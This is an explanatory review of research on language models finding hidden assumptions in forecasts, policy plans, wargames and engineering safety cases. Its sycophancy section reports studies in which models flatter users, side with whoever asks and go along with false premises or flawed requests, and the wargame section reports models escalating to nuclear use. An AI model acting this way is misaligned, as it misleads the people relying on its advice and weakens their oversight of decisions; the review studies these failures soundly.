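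A raw overlap of, say, 20% is hard to interpret because it depends on cluster sizes. A crux alone in its cluster can never count as shared, while a large cluster almost always counts as shared. Reber and colleagues therefore kept the clusters and randomly shuffled the labels that show which list each crux came from. After shuffling, a cluster of two has a 51% chance of containing both labels, and a cluster of five has a 95% chance. The average of these chances over all clusters is the permutation baseline, the overlap expected if both lists were random samples from a single pool.

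The overlap between the cruxes the model named in advance and the many-rollout cruxes was far below this baseline. In basketball, the overlap was 13.4%, against a baseline of 39.2%, and 55 of the 59 games were below their own baselines. For Metaculus, the overlap was 39.9%, against a baseline of 70.9%, and 13 of the 15 events were below their own baselines.

To compare these results fairly with the cruxes from one rollout, the researchers removed every many-rollout crux that came from a pair including that rollout, and scored both lists again:

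| Source of forecasts | How the model found the cruxes | Overlap | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | In advance | 14.6% | 41.4% |
| Basketball | From one rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus | In advance | 35.1% | 56.9% |
| Metaculus | From one rollout | 48.5% | 44.0% |

Reading one rollout works better than predicting the cruxes in advance, but it still misses many of them. In basketball, the dozen or so cruxes from one rollout covered 29% of the cruxes found across many rollouts, while the 25 named in advance covered 26%.

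Reber and colleagues say that models asked for their cruxes do worse than a random shuffle. An overlap below this baseline means that the cruxes the models state and the many-rollout cruxes are about systematically different things. It doesn't mean that random guesses would have been better, because a shuffled list contains real many-rollout cruxes, which a guesser wouldn't have.

In basketball, the number of distinct cruxes rose from about four with two rollouts to 28 with nine, with no sign of levelling off. Five rollouts found 61% of the cruxes that all nine found together, and seven found 83%, so even nine probably don't give a complete list. For the Metaculus events, the number seemed to level off at about five, but the clusters were so broad that each may contain several different questions.

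Comparing the rollouts in pairs may not be necessary. When the researchers extracted cruxes from each rollout separately and pooled them, the result was close to the baseline (28.2% against 30.8% in basketball). Most of the benefit apparently comes from having several rollouts, so a user could ask for the same forecast several times, list each answer's premises and look for the differences.

### Why the model's predictions missed

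The experiment by Reber and colleagues supports the conclusion that small models are bad at predicting where their own forecasts will differ. It does not support their broader conclusion that high-stakes decisions require the many-rollout method.

The direction of the result is fairly secure. It held for three open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters, and under looser and stricter definitions of a match. But all three models are much weaker than the best current ones. The size of the gap is also unstable. A second set of predictions changed the Metaculus gap by about 10 points, and using a different model to extract the cruxes changed the basketball gap by about 11.

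For Metaculus, the predicting model was also at a disadvantage because it saw only the text of the question, while the rollouts could search the web. In the Frontier case, the model generated a question about whether the airline would keep enough cash to avoid bankruptcy. The rollouts had found the bankruptcy of Spirit Airlines, a rival, and Frontier's poor score on a standard measure of bankruptcy risk. Without web access, the model could hardly have predicted an argument about either.

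The basketball test avoids this problem because the predicting model was given every scouting report, but it has another. Each rollout used only one report per team, so two rollouts could differ only because one report mentioned a fact that another left out. One many-rollout crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game on 7 March, which anyone can look up. In advance, the model had proposed the question of whether free throws would decide the game, which is vague but at least had no known answer yet. The scoring gives every crux equal weight, so missing the turnover statistic counted as much as missing a question whose answer would have reversed the forecast.

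Vagueness explains only part of the gap. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions, 97% of the new cruxes included a value, up from 32%. The gap shrank from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the baseline fell, and the overlap stayed at about 17%. The model became more precise about facts that didn't differ between its rollouts.

The definition of a crux is the biggest limitation for a reviewer of plans. Suppose ten rollouts judge whether the licensing plan will work. If four expect developers to move abroad and six expect them to stay, comparing the rollouts will reveal that assumption, but it won't reveal the assumption that danger rises with compute if all ten accept it. A model can also do badly on this test and still be good at finding hidden assumptions, because the test doesn't measure whether it can identify the premises an argument needs. Reber and colleagues leave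 open how to extend the method to plans and reports, which have no single probability for rollouts to disagree about.

### Scoring cruxes by market prices

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) judges a crux by whether its answer changes what people believe. The researchers took 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on world events, and asked eight models for one crux per question. Each crux had to be a yes-or-no question that events would settle within a given 30-day period. The models couldn't search the web, but each received the same set of up to ten earlier news articles. Another model later identified when events had settled each crux, and the researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that moment with its average price in the 24 hours after.

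The score estimates the value of information, which is how much the answer to the crux is expected to reduce uncertainty about the main question:

value = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Here p is the probability of the main event before the crux is settled, p₁ and p₀ are its probabilities after a yes and a no, and q is the chance of a yes. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at 1 bit when the probability is 50%.

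Suppose a market gives a licensing law a 50% chance of passing, and a committee is equally likely to approve or reject it this month. Approval would raise the price to 60%, and rejection would lower it to 40%. Either way, entropy would fall from 1 bit to 0.971 bits, so the committee's vote would provide 0.029 bits of information about whether the law will pass.

In reality, the vote goes only one way, and nobody sees what the price would have done otherwise. Dai and colleagues therefore score the move that did happen, from p to p′:

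score = p′ × log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) × log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

This also gives 0.029 for a move from 50% to 60%. Its average over many cruxes is the value of information if market prices are unbiased and each crux caused the corresponding move.

The table converts some of the average scores into a single price move from 50% that would earn the same score.

| Crux chosen by | Average score (bits) | Equivalent move from 50% |
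|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best model) | 0.016 | to about 57% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (worst model) | 0.009 | to about 56% |
| Random timing | 0.007 | to about 55% |
| Hindsight | 0.129 | to about 71% |

Random timing scores above zero because prices are always moving. The best model roughly doubled that score, but the difference is equivalent to only two or three percentage points on an even bet. The model's 95% interval runs from 0.009 to 0.023 and overlaps that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several years older. Only three of the eight models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and the researchers didn't correct for having tested eight. A model could also gain a small advantage just by choosing a crux with a date when news was likely, such as a scheduled vote.

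The hindsight score isn't a realistic target either, because it comes from the largest price move in each period, which may have been noise or an event nobody could have foreseen. So it's unclear how much better a model could do.

The scores also depend heavily on wording. One question was whether anyone would return the stolen Louvre jewels by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 found the same underlying issue but worded it differently. Claude asked whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The police arrested two suspects on 25 October, and the price moved enough to earn Claude's crux 0.135 bits. Charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, and DeepSeek's crux earned 0.002 bits.

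Some evidence suggests that the scores measure something useful. They correlated strongly (0.90) with general capability across the eight models, so newer models may well do better. When Dai and colleagues gave three other models Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes and the answers to them, the average squared error of their forecasts fell from 0.198 to 0.176. But the answers contained information from the future, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

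Unlike a comparison of rollouts, a market can reveal the importance of an assumption that everyone shared, because the price moves when events prove it wrong. But the method only works for questions that events soon settle. Whether tests reveal danger in general won't be settled by any particular date, and a strategy may depend on that for decades.

### The "AI 2027" timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A supplement presents the group's timelines model, a computer simulation that estimates when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task their best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), published two months later, a computational physicist who writes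 as titotal found that one assumption about the shape of a curve largely determined when part of the simulation predicted a superhuman coder would arrive.

The curve shows the "time horizon" of AI systems, a measure from the research organisation METR. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The simulation started at 15 minutes in 2025, and the first doubling took 4.5 months. The version that caused the trouble had a weight of 40% to 45%. In it, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the second took 4.05 months, the third about 3.65, and so on.

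The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months, so the curve fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years. The next table compares it with an ordinary exponential curve, on which every doubling takes 4.5 months. A working year here is 2,000 hours.

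| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months if doubling time is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 hours | 29 | 45 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 40 | 90 |
| 40 | 137 million working years | 44 | 180 |
| No limit | Infinite | 45 | Never |

The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula. If AI in 2025 could handle only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, it would need about 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes. Those doublings would take 44 months, and the horizon would become infinite one month later.

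The definition of a superhuman coder also has little effect on the forecast. One of the group's forecasters required a horizon of a month and a half, and another, Eli Lifland, required ten years. Lifland's standard is 80 times as high, but on this curve, before any other adjustments, it takes only about eight months longer to reach. With a constant doubling time, it would take more than two years longer.

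The full simulation was less rigid because it also gave weight to slower curves. When a Reddit user ran it with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still around the middle of 2026, but the median date was 2035.

The supplement stated the 10% rule but didn't give the equation or mention that the rule makes today's AI abilities almost irrelevant to the date. Readers could therefore see the premise and still miss what it implied. The simulation also treated 10% as exact, although lowering it to 8% moves the limit from 45 months to 56.

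Past data couldn't justify the choice of curve. titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the data about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with plausible arguments for it, and the dates they gave for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

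### The reply and later revisions

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo first replied in the comments and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The team published a full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, in December 2025. They accepted the algebra but said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. For example, if the starting horizon were four doublings lower, at just under a minute, the first doubling would take about 6.9 months and the curve would reach infinity after 69 months instead of 45.

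This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't explain why a curve that starts at 15 minutes should reach infinity in 45 months. The team gives two arguments for growth of this general kind. One is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and a curve that reaches infinity in finite time must eventually rise faster than an exponential. The other is that long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can do a month's work needs to learn relatively little to do two months' work.

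titotal doubts the second argument because language models learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. titotal also points out that the curve would eventually take AI from tasks of a thousand working years to tasks of ten thousand in about five weeks, and asks what could cause such a jump. Both of the team's arguments support some kind of accelerating curve. Neither supports 10% in particular, and Lifland agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary.

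Corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the team itself, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Nine months of the delay came from fixing a coding error that titotal had found in a different part of the simulation, which estimates how much AI speeds up AI research. The team kept its position on the curve itself and said it should have given accelerating growth more weight.

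The forecasts have since moved back towards the original date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group was looking for ways to depend less on the curve. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that disagreement about the curve's shape could lead to "vastly different predictions", and added methods based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

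In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. The scenario's date may therefore be about right. That wouldn't justify the 10% rule, because the new forecast is based on measurements that didn't exist in April 2025.

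### Whether a language model would find the flaw

There seems to be no published test of whether a language model, given only the original supplement, would find the problem with the curve. One human reader, who later wrote *The practical value of flawed models* in reply to titotal, came close while experimenting with the simulation's code. This reader set the probability of the accelerating curve to almost zero because it looked suspicious, but didn't notice how strange the curve was.

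A current model may have read the critique, which is widely available online, so giving it the supplement wouldn't be a fair test. A better test would put the same mathematics into a new document, perhaps a forecast of battery prices in which each halving takes 10% less time than the last. It would also include a control version in which the speed of halving depends on the current price, as the AI Futures Project recommends for its own curve. A reviewer who understood the flaw would report that the starting price hardly affects the date only for the first version.

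When a forecast comes with code, a model that can run programs can test the forecast by changing one input at a time and seeing which changes move the answer, as the Reddit user did. This would find a number that the forecast depends on even if every rollout agreed on that number. But it only tests the options that the programmers included, so somebody still has to think of the rival curve that fits the data equally well.

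## Questioning policy proposals and plans

Most policy proposals have no code to run or market price to watch, so a reviewer has to question the text itself. An official might ask a language model for the assumptions behind a licensing plan, or ask it for the regulator's staffing budget and hope it mentions that the plan depends on tests that can detect danger. Raising the assumption unprompted is probably harder, because a request for a budget doesn't indicate that anything is missing.

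### Assumptions that models volunteer

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) measured how often models mention an assumption without being asked about it. They had 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic write programs that predict risk from past records in child welfare, health care and employment. An agency could use such predictions to decide who gets help.

In the child-welfare case, hotline workers decide which calls to investigate. The agency wants to know how much danger a child is in if nobody investigates, and uses a second call about the same child within six months as a sign of danger. But past investigations changed what happened next. Suppose that, for a certain kind of case, the chance of a second call is 30% if the family gets no help and 10% if it does. If the agency helped half of these families, the rate in its records would be 20%. A program trained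 on all the records would underestimate the danger of ignoring a call.

One solution is to train the program only on cases that the agency did not investigate. This works only if, among children with similar records, those the agency investigated would have faced the same risk without help as those it did not. Statisticians call this assumption conditional ignorability. It fails if, for example, workers investigated whenever the caller sounded frightened but nobody recorded the caller's tone. The remaining cases would then be safer than their records indicate, and the program would again underestimate the danger.

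Zhang and Coston tried seven prompts, 30 times per model on each dataset. One prompt told the model to train only on the cases without intervention. Nearly every response did so, but few named any assumption that the method needs:

| Setting | Six older models | Five frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 4.0% (7 of 174) | 36.0% (54 of 150) |
| Health care | 2.8% (5 of 180) | 11.3% (17 of 150) |
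| Employment | 0.6% (1 of 180) | 16.0% (24 of 150) |
| All three | 2.4% (13 of 534) | 21.1% (95 of 450) |

The marking was generous. A response got credit for naming one assumption, even if it left out others and did not discuss whether the one it named was plausible.

Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of its 30 child-welfare responses, accounting for more than half of the frontier-model responses that did so in that setting. It named one in only seven of 30 responses on employment and three of 30 on health care, although the same method needs the same assumption there. GPT-6 Sol named one in only one of its 90 responses. Whether a model names an assumption unprompted therefore depends on the subject as well as the model, so a good result in one field is a poor guide to results in another.

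The models can state the assumption, despite the low rates. Another prompt described how the agency would use the predictions and mentioned that its services might protect children, but left the choice of method to the model. With this prompt, the frontier models named an assumption in 133 of the 139 child-welfare responses that Zhang and Coston could score on this measure, or 96%. The rates were 63% for health care and 58% for employment.

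A likely reason is that a model explains when a method works if it chose the method itself, but treats the choice as settled if the user made it. The two prompts differ in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't prove this. If this explanation is right, an official who writes "draft the licence conditions for training runs above this threshold" will hear less about the plan's assumptions than one who writes "we want to catch dangerous models before release" and asks how.

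The plainest prompt was just a request for a program to predict second calls and inform future screening decisions. In 80% of child-welfare responses, the frontier models explained that past investigations had distorted the records, but only 23% of the programs corrected for this. Many of the responses without a correction included a warning that the program didn't estimate what the risk would be without help. A colleague who receives only the program would miss that warning. The same could happen with a policy paper if the model's caveats are in a covering note and the minister sees only the plan.

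Models disclose more when asked directly. In a follow-up with the six older models, Zhang and Coston asked each model whether its choice of training records avoided the distortion. For 306 of the 410 programs that had not solved the problem, the model answered that its approach didn't try to avoid it. But the answers sometimes changed with the answer format. Each model answered the question in two formats, one with percentages and one with categories such as "somewhat confident". In 331 of 1,260 cases, it replied that the question didn't apply when the options were percentages, but gave a level of confidence when they were categories.

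Conditional ignorability is also easy to recognise because statistics textbooks discuss it by name, unlike the assumption that developers will stay in the country.

### HiddenLens

Software requirements resemble very short plans. "The system shall process user requests quickly" states an aim, and the developers who read it have to guess what "quickly" means and how many users there will be. Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, built a system that looks for such gaps. It has six layers:

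1. **Flagging words.** BERT, the older Google model from the warrant experiments, scores each word by how evenly the model's attention is spread around it. High scores are supposed to indicate vague words, and the layer flags up to four.
2. **Stating assumptions.** A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads the requirement and the flagged words. For each word, it writes the hidden assumption, the risk if the assumption is wrong, and a question for the analyst.
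3. **Sorting.** A second BERT model assigns each assumption to one of six categories: performance, security, scalability, usability, reliability or rules specific to the field.
4. **Suggesting answers.** Llama offers three to five specific answers to each question, such as "within 200 ms".
5. **Checking.** The analyst picks an answer, writes a different one or asks for the question in plainer English.
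6. **Rewriting.** A program replaces the vague word with the analyst's answer.

Singh and colleagues define a hidden assumption as something the text doesn't state but a competent software architect would have to assume to build the requirement correctly. This is close to Ennis's needed assumption. They distinguish hidden assumptions from vagueness and say that "no linguistic signal marks their absence", yet their first layer searches for such a signal. It flags every word that scores above 60% of the highest score in the sentence, so it always flags at least one word, however precise the sentence is.

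All the later layers depend on the words flagged by the first layer. In the licensing plan, the first layer might flag "dangerous", and the second might then generate a useful question about what counts as dangerous. But no word in the plan refers to the possibility that developers move abroad, so the system has no obvious way to identify it.

Singh and colleagues tested three prompts for the second layer. The first only described the task, the second added three solved examples, and the third also showed the reasoning behind them. They compared the results with those of two older rule-based tools and a language model that received no flagged words.

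| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of vague words | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| QuARS, a grammar-based tool | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Language model, task description only | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| HiddenLens, task description only | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| HiddenLens, with examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| HiddenLens, with examples and reasoning | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Flagging words in advance raised F1 by only 0.03, while the examples and reasoning raised it by another 0.14. Singh and colleagues did not test the examples without the flagged words, so a single good prompt might do almost as well as the full system.

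The answer key is the biggest reason for doubt. It contains 312 requirements and 847 assumptions. The paper calls the annotation manual and reports good agreement between annotators, but the procedure it describes is automatic. A program asks a language model to list the assumptions behind each requirement and skips any requirement for which the list is empty. If the key was made this way, the scores mostly measure how well one language model agrees with another, and they give little information about assumptions that both would miss. Skipping requirements with empty lists also removes the controls, so the test can't show whether HiddenLens would invent assumptions for a requirement that has none.

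The matching rule adds more noise. It counts an answer as correct if enough of its words appear in the same order in the key. So "tests miss danger" would match "tests reveal danger", because two of the three words are the same, while "the evaluations are informative" wouldn't match.

A model can also add new assumptions when it clarifies vague terms. In the paper's hospital example, the requirements mention daily "reports". The system offered four interpretations, and the user chose "compliance audit trails with timestamped events". The system then wrote this into the requirement, although nothing in the original text suggests that the hospital wanted audit trails. A policy assistant could similarly replace "dangerous models" with a precise definition that no legislator had considered, which would make the plan look more complete.

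### Tensions in policy documents

*Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation* (Vasileiou and Derendiaeva, 2026) analyzes 100 excerpts from disaster plans in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. A language model extracts the arguments stated in each one. The system then labels each argument "deliberative" if it's about participation and shared decisions, or "managerial" if it's about compliance and official procedure. Fixed rules mark where one argument undercuts another. For example, a plan may promise that the community will share in decisions and later say that an agency will inform the public. The rules treat the second passage as reducing the community's role in the first.

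This can reveal a conflict that the document never mentions, and a reader can trace each link to a rule or to a recorded answer from the model. But the system doesn't supply missing premises, because it extracts only explicit arguments. Its rules also treat every argument as support for the document's stated objective. In the licensing plan, "the regulator will test each model" would count as support for catching dangerous models, even if the tests don't work.

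### Sycophancy and the user's framing

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It arises partly because developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Sycophancy makes hidden assumptions harder to surface because the most useful answer is often the one the plan's author least wants to read. It is also hard to detect. If a model lists 20 true and harmless assumptions but omits the one that would make the plan fail, a fact-checker would find no error in the list.

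A model can also accept the user's framing of a question. If an official asks how high the compute threshold should be, such a model suggests a number, when it should first ask whether danger depends on compute at all. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people. The models accepted the user's framing in nearly nine out of ten responses, compared with about six out of ten for people. When given the same moral conflict from each side in turn, the models sided with whoever was asking in 48% of cases.

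These were models from 2025, and the questions were about people's personal lives. Officials may word their questions more neutrally than someone describing a quarrel, but they may also be more committed to their plans.

A false premise is a harder case for a sycophantic model, because going along with it means producing something wrong. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered theorems to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Current models are much better at mathematics and would probably catch more of these errors. But a model can refute a false theorem from the text alone, which it can rarely do with a doubtful premise in a policy.

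The experiment by Zhang and Coston is more recent and closer to office work. With the plainest prompt, GPT-6 Astra explained the problem with the child-welfare records in 28 of 30 responses, but none of its 30 programs solved it. Misleading claims to have estimated the right risk were rare, appearing in five of the frontier models' 450 responses to that prompt and 20 of the older models' 529. The newer models therefore often mention a flaw in the request and then carry it out anyway. That may be reasonable when the user knows about the flaw and still wants the program, but a busy user may take the finished program as a sign that the request was sound.

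Asking for harsh criticism doesn't solve the problem, because a model can also please the user by inventing faults. Similarly, a strict prompt led models to reject most of the sound research proposals in SoundnessBench. A neutral request is safer, such as "list what must be true for this plan to work, and say which of these claims the text supports".

### Assistants that attack a plan

A red team is a group that attacks its own side's plan to find the weak points before an opponent does. (AI developers also use "red-teaming" to mean trying to break a model's safeguards, which is a different activity.) Language models can take over parts of this work, most obviously the key assumptions check, the devil's advocate role and the premortem.

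A model can lead a team through the key assumptions check by writing the first list of assumptions and then challenging each one. Writing the list takes the model seconds, so the team can spend its hour or two on the later steps. The team should probably rely on the model least when cutting the list down, because models have often been worse at picking out the important assumptions than at listing assumptions.

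There is more direct evidence on using a language model as a devil's advocate. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment in which groups made decisions with the help of an AI system's recommendations. A language model argued against either the AI's recommendation or the majority of the group. There was some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups to follow the AI when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. The advocate usually didn't make the task feel like much more work. The experiment didn't count hidden assumptions, so it supports using a model to challenge another model's advice but not the broader claim that such an advocate improves plans.

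In a premortem, the group imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. For the licensing plan, one story might begin with somebody training a harmful model below the threshold. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) found that the exercise lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but it doesn't show that people found the right problems.

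A language model can write many such stories. Generating each one in a separate conversation would make sense, because separate forecasts reveal disagreements that a single forecast hides. No published trial seems to have measured how many more load-bearing assumptions a team finds with an AI-assisted premortem or key assumptions check, or how often the team then makes a better decision.

The evidence for the human versions of these techniques is not much better, as Artner, Girven and Bruce found in their review for RAND. It is therefore unknown whether a model's key assumptions check is better than an analyst's. The weak evidence for the human techniques is a reason to test both versions and doesn't justify assuming that the model's version works.

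A fair trial would need to measure what people do with the model's output as well as the output itself. Zhang and Coston describe an experiment at Anthropic in which expert analysts worked with AI agents that the researchers had randomly instructed to favour certain methods. The experts followed the agent's preference in 86% of choices, and in 92% of choices about which outcome to measure. If planners defer to an assistant in the same way, they may not discuss an assumption that is missing from its list.

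To test whether an assistant narrows a team's search for assumptions, researchers could give comparable teams the same plan with several known weak premises. Some teams would work alone, some would use an ordinary assistant, and some would use an assistant that never mentions one of the premises. The search would be narrower if the last group found that premise less often than the teams working alone. The researchers should also record whether each team changed the plan, since a team can list the right assumption and still ignore it.

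### Wargames played by models

In a wargame, players make decisions for opposing sides and an umpire rules on what happens next. Wargames are a natural way to look for assumptions about how other people will react, such as that developers will not move abroad. Language models can now play every side and act as the umpire, so a planner could run hundreds of games in a day.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no such game should inform planning, doctrine, policy or the response to a crisis without a safety case that outsiders can audit. The paper names five ways in which these games fail. In a game about the licensing plan, they might look like this:

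- **Decision laundering.** A minister who already supports the plan runs the game and presents the result as independent advice.
- **Adjudication opacity.** The umpire rules that the regulator caught a dangerous model, and nobody can find out why.
- **Role collapse.** The model playing a reckless developer drifts into the voice of a careful policy analyst and applies for a licence.
- **Escalation through adjudication.** The umpire's rulings, rather than the players' choices, turn a trade dispute over licences into an international crisis.
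- **Failure of strategic imagination.** No player thinks of training a small model on the answers of a large one.

These failures arise because the language model determines both what the players try and what happens as a result. If the model assumes that tests reveal danger, the developers it plays may never try to fool the tests, and its umpire may not let them succeed if they do. The plan then succeeds in the game because it rests on the same assumption.

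Other research supports parts of this case. *Shall We Play a Game?* and similar work treat wargames as a setting where models could influence large decisions, but the models' answers can be unstable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models made different decisions when researchers reworded a crisis prompt or ran it again. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a wargame about Arctic defence, found that an AI adversary can behave too rationally, underplaying leaders' psychology and political volatility. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites a review of 35 studies that used language models to simulate people. In 15 of them, the only evidence that the simulation was valid was that it seemed plausible.

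Supporters of model-run games point out that traditional wargaming is also flawed. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* describes it as costly and opaque, and argues that wider access to AI tools would bring more diverse ideas into foreign policy. ARI, an American policy group, wants the Department of War to create a centre for AI-assisted crisis simulation. Among other tasks, the centre would establish measures of effectiveness, which suggests that even supporters haven't yet agreed on any.

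How people set up the games may also be part of the trouble. In one well-known simulation, in which leading models ran opposing states, the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models. An article in War on the Rocks describes games with no specified goals and no menu of moves, and suggests that models escalate because of the objectives they receive rather than a built-in disposition. It acknowledges that three cases with a few runs each can't settle the question. If the explanation is right, better design could reduce escalation, but the designer's choice of goals, which is a hidden assumption of any plan that relies on the game, could also decide the result.

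GPS-Bench checks the validity of simulations by reconstructing political actors from public records and scoring their simulated behaviour against what the real actors did. Passing would provide some evidence that a simulation is accurate as well as plausible. Simulations of a new policy are harder to check this way, because no country has had an identical licensing law whose effects could be compared with the game's results. For old policies, a model may reproduce what happened from its training data.

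The case for these games is stronger when planners use them to raise questions rather than predict outcomes. If a developer moves abroad in one game out of 50, the planner can look into how much moving would cost and how far the law reaches, without needing the game to be realistic. Another War on the Rocks article objects that wargames between language models provide data about the models, not about human behaviour. This objection is serious for a forecast of what developers will do, but much weaker for a list of things they could do. Matlin accepts open-ended games only as stress tests of AI systems that influence decisions. Requiring a full safety case before a planner may follow up a suggestion from a game seems too strict if the planner checks the suggestion by other means.

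The planner still has to know when to distrust the game's results. *SIRIS* (2026) tests a similar skill in computer-systems research: whether a language model can recognise when a simulator's limitations invalidate its recommended design. In a wargame, the most dangerous limitation is that the model can leave out a possibility entirely. Even if the licensing plan succeeds in fifty games, this is weak evidence that it would succeed in reality, because the model may have made the same assumption in every game.

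## Finding gaps in engineering safety cases

A safety case sets out its reasoning one step at a time, rather than over pages of prose as a policy proposal usually does, so a reviewer can point to the step that fails. Engineers have used safety cases for more than fifty years to get approval for aircraft, railways, medical devices and other systems that can kill people. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents.

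Even a long safety case can rest on an assumption that nobody wrote down. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan. The investigation found that everyone involved with the aircraft's safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" (recounted in Khakzad Shahandashti, 2024, *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*).

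### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

A safety case starts from a claim about the whole system and breaks it down into smaller claims, until each is small enough to support with evidence such as test results. Arguments explain why the smaller claims justify the larger ones. The context describes the conditions in which the claims and arguments are supposed to hold.

Many engineers draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses the words "goal" for a claim, "strategy" for an argument and "solution" for a piece of evidence. Here is a small case, invented for illustration, about a delivery drone:

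- **Goal 1:** If its battery runs low, the drone will land without hurting anyone.
  - **Context:** Daytime deliveries on routes of up to five kilometres.
  - **Assumption:** The wind stays below 40 km/h.
  - **Strategy:** Show that the drone notices the low battery in time and has somewhere to land.
    - **Goal 2:** The drone detects a low battery at least three minutes before the battery is empty.
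      - **Solution:** Laboratory tests of 200 batteries.
    - **Goal 3:** From any point on its route, the drone can reach an approved landing site within three minutes.
      - **Solution:** Simulated flights along every route.

In the diagram, goals are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms and solutions are circles. Arrows connect each goal to whatever supports it. A hollow diamond under a goal means the engineers haven't supported it yet.

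The engineers wrote the assumption about wind in the notation's box for assumptions, so it isn't hidden. Hidden assumptions are the ones the case needs but no box states. The notation makes it easy to see when a goal has no evidence beneath it, but it doesn't show when a strategy has left something out.

### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting

Engineers sort defeaters by the part of the case that they attack:

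| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example from the drone case |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | The drone may not detect a low battery, because its charge sensor sometimes freezes |
| Undermining | A piece of evidence | The laboratory tested only new batteries, and old ones run down faster |
| Undercutting | An inference | There may be people standing on the landing site |

The undercutting defeater is the closest to a hidden assumption. The drone could detect the low battery in time and reach an approved site within three minutes, as Goals 2 and 3 state, and still land on a child. The negation test therefore shows that the strategy needs the unstated premise that the sites are empty.

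An undermining defeater usually exposes a hidden assumption too, that the evidence represents real use. The laboratory tests support Goal 2 only if batteries in service behave like the new ones tested.

A rebutting defeater may not expose a hidden assumption. The case already states that the drone detects a low battery, and the frozen sensor is a reason to think that claim is false. An engineer could go on to infer a hidden assumption from it, such as that the laboratory tested the batteries together with their sensors, but the defeater itself doesn't identify that assumption.

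These categories overlap. "Old batteries run down faster" undermines the tests but could also rebut Goal 2, so its label depends partly on which part of the argument a reviewer applies it to. The distinction still helps in interpreting the experiments, because a model can score well on defeaters in general while finding few that concern unstated premises.

Some engineers use a method called eliminative argumentation, in which they write defeaters into the case itself. Each doubt gets its own box, and the engineers either answer it with evidence or leave it in the case as a remaining risk. The more doubts they eliminate, the more confident they can be in the claim. The method needs a good supply of doubts, and several research teams have tried to generate them with language models.
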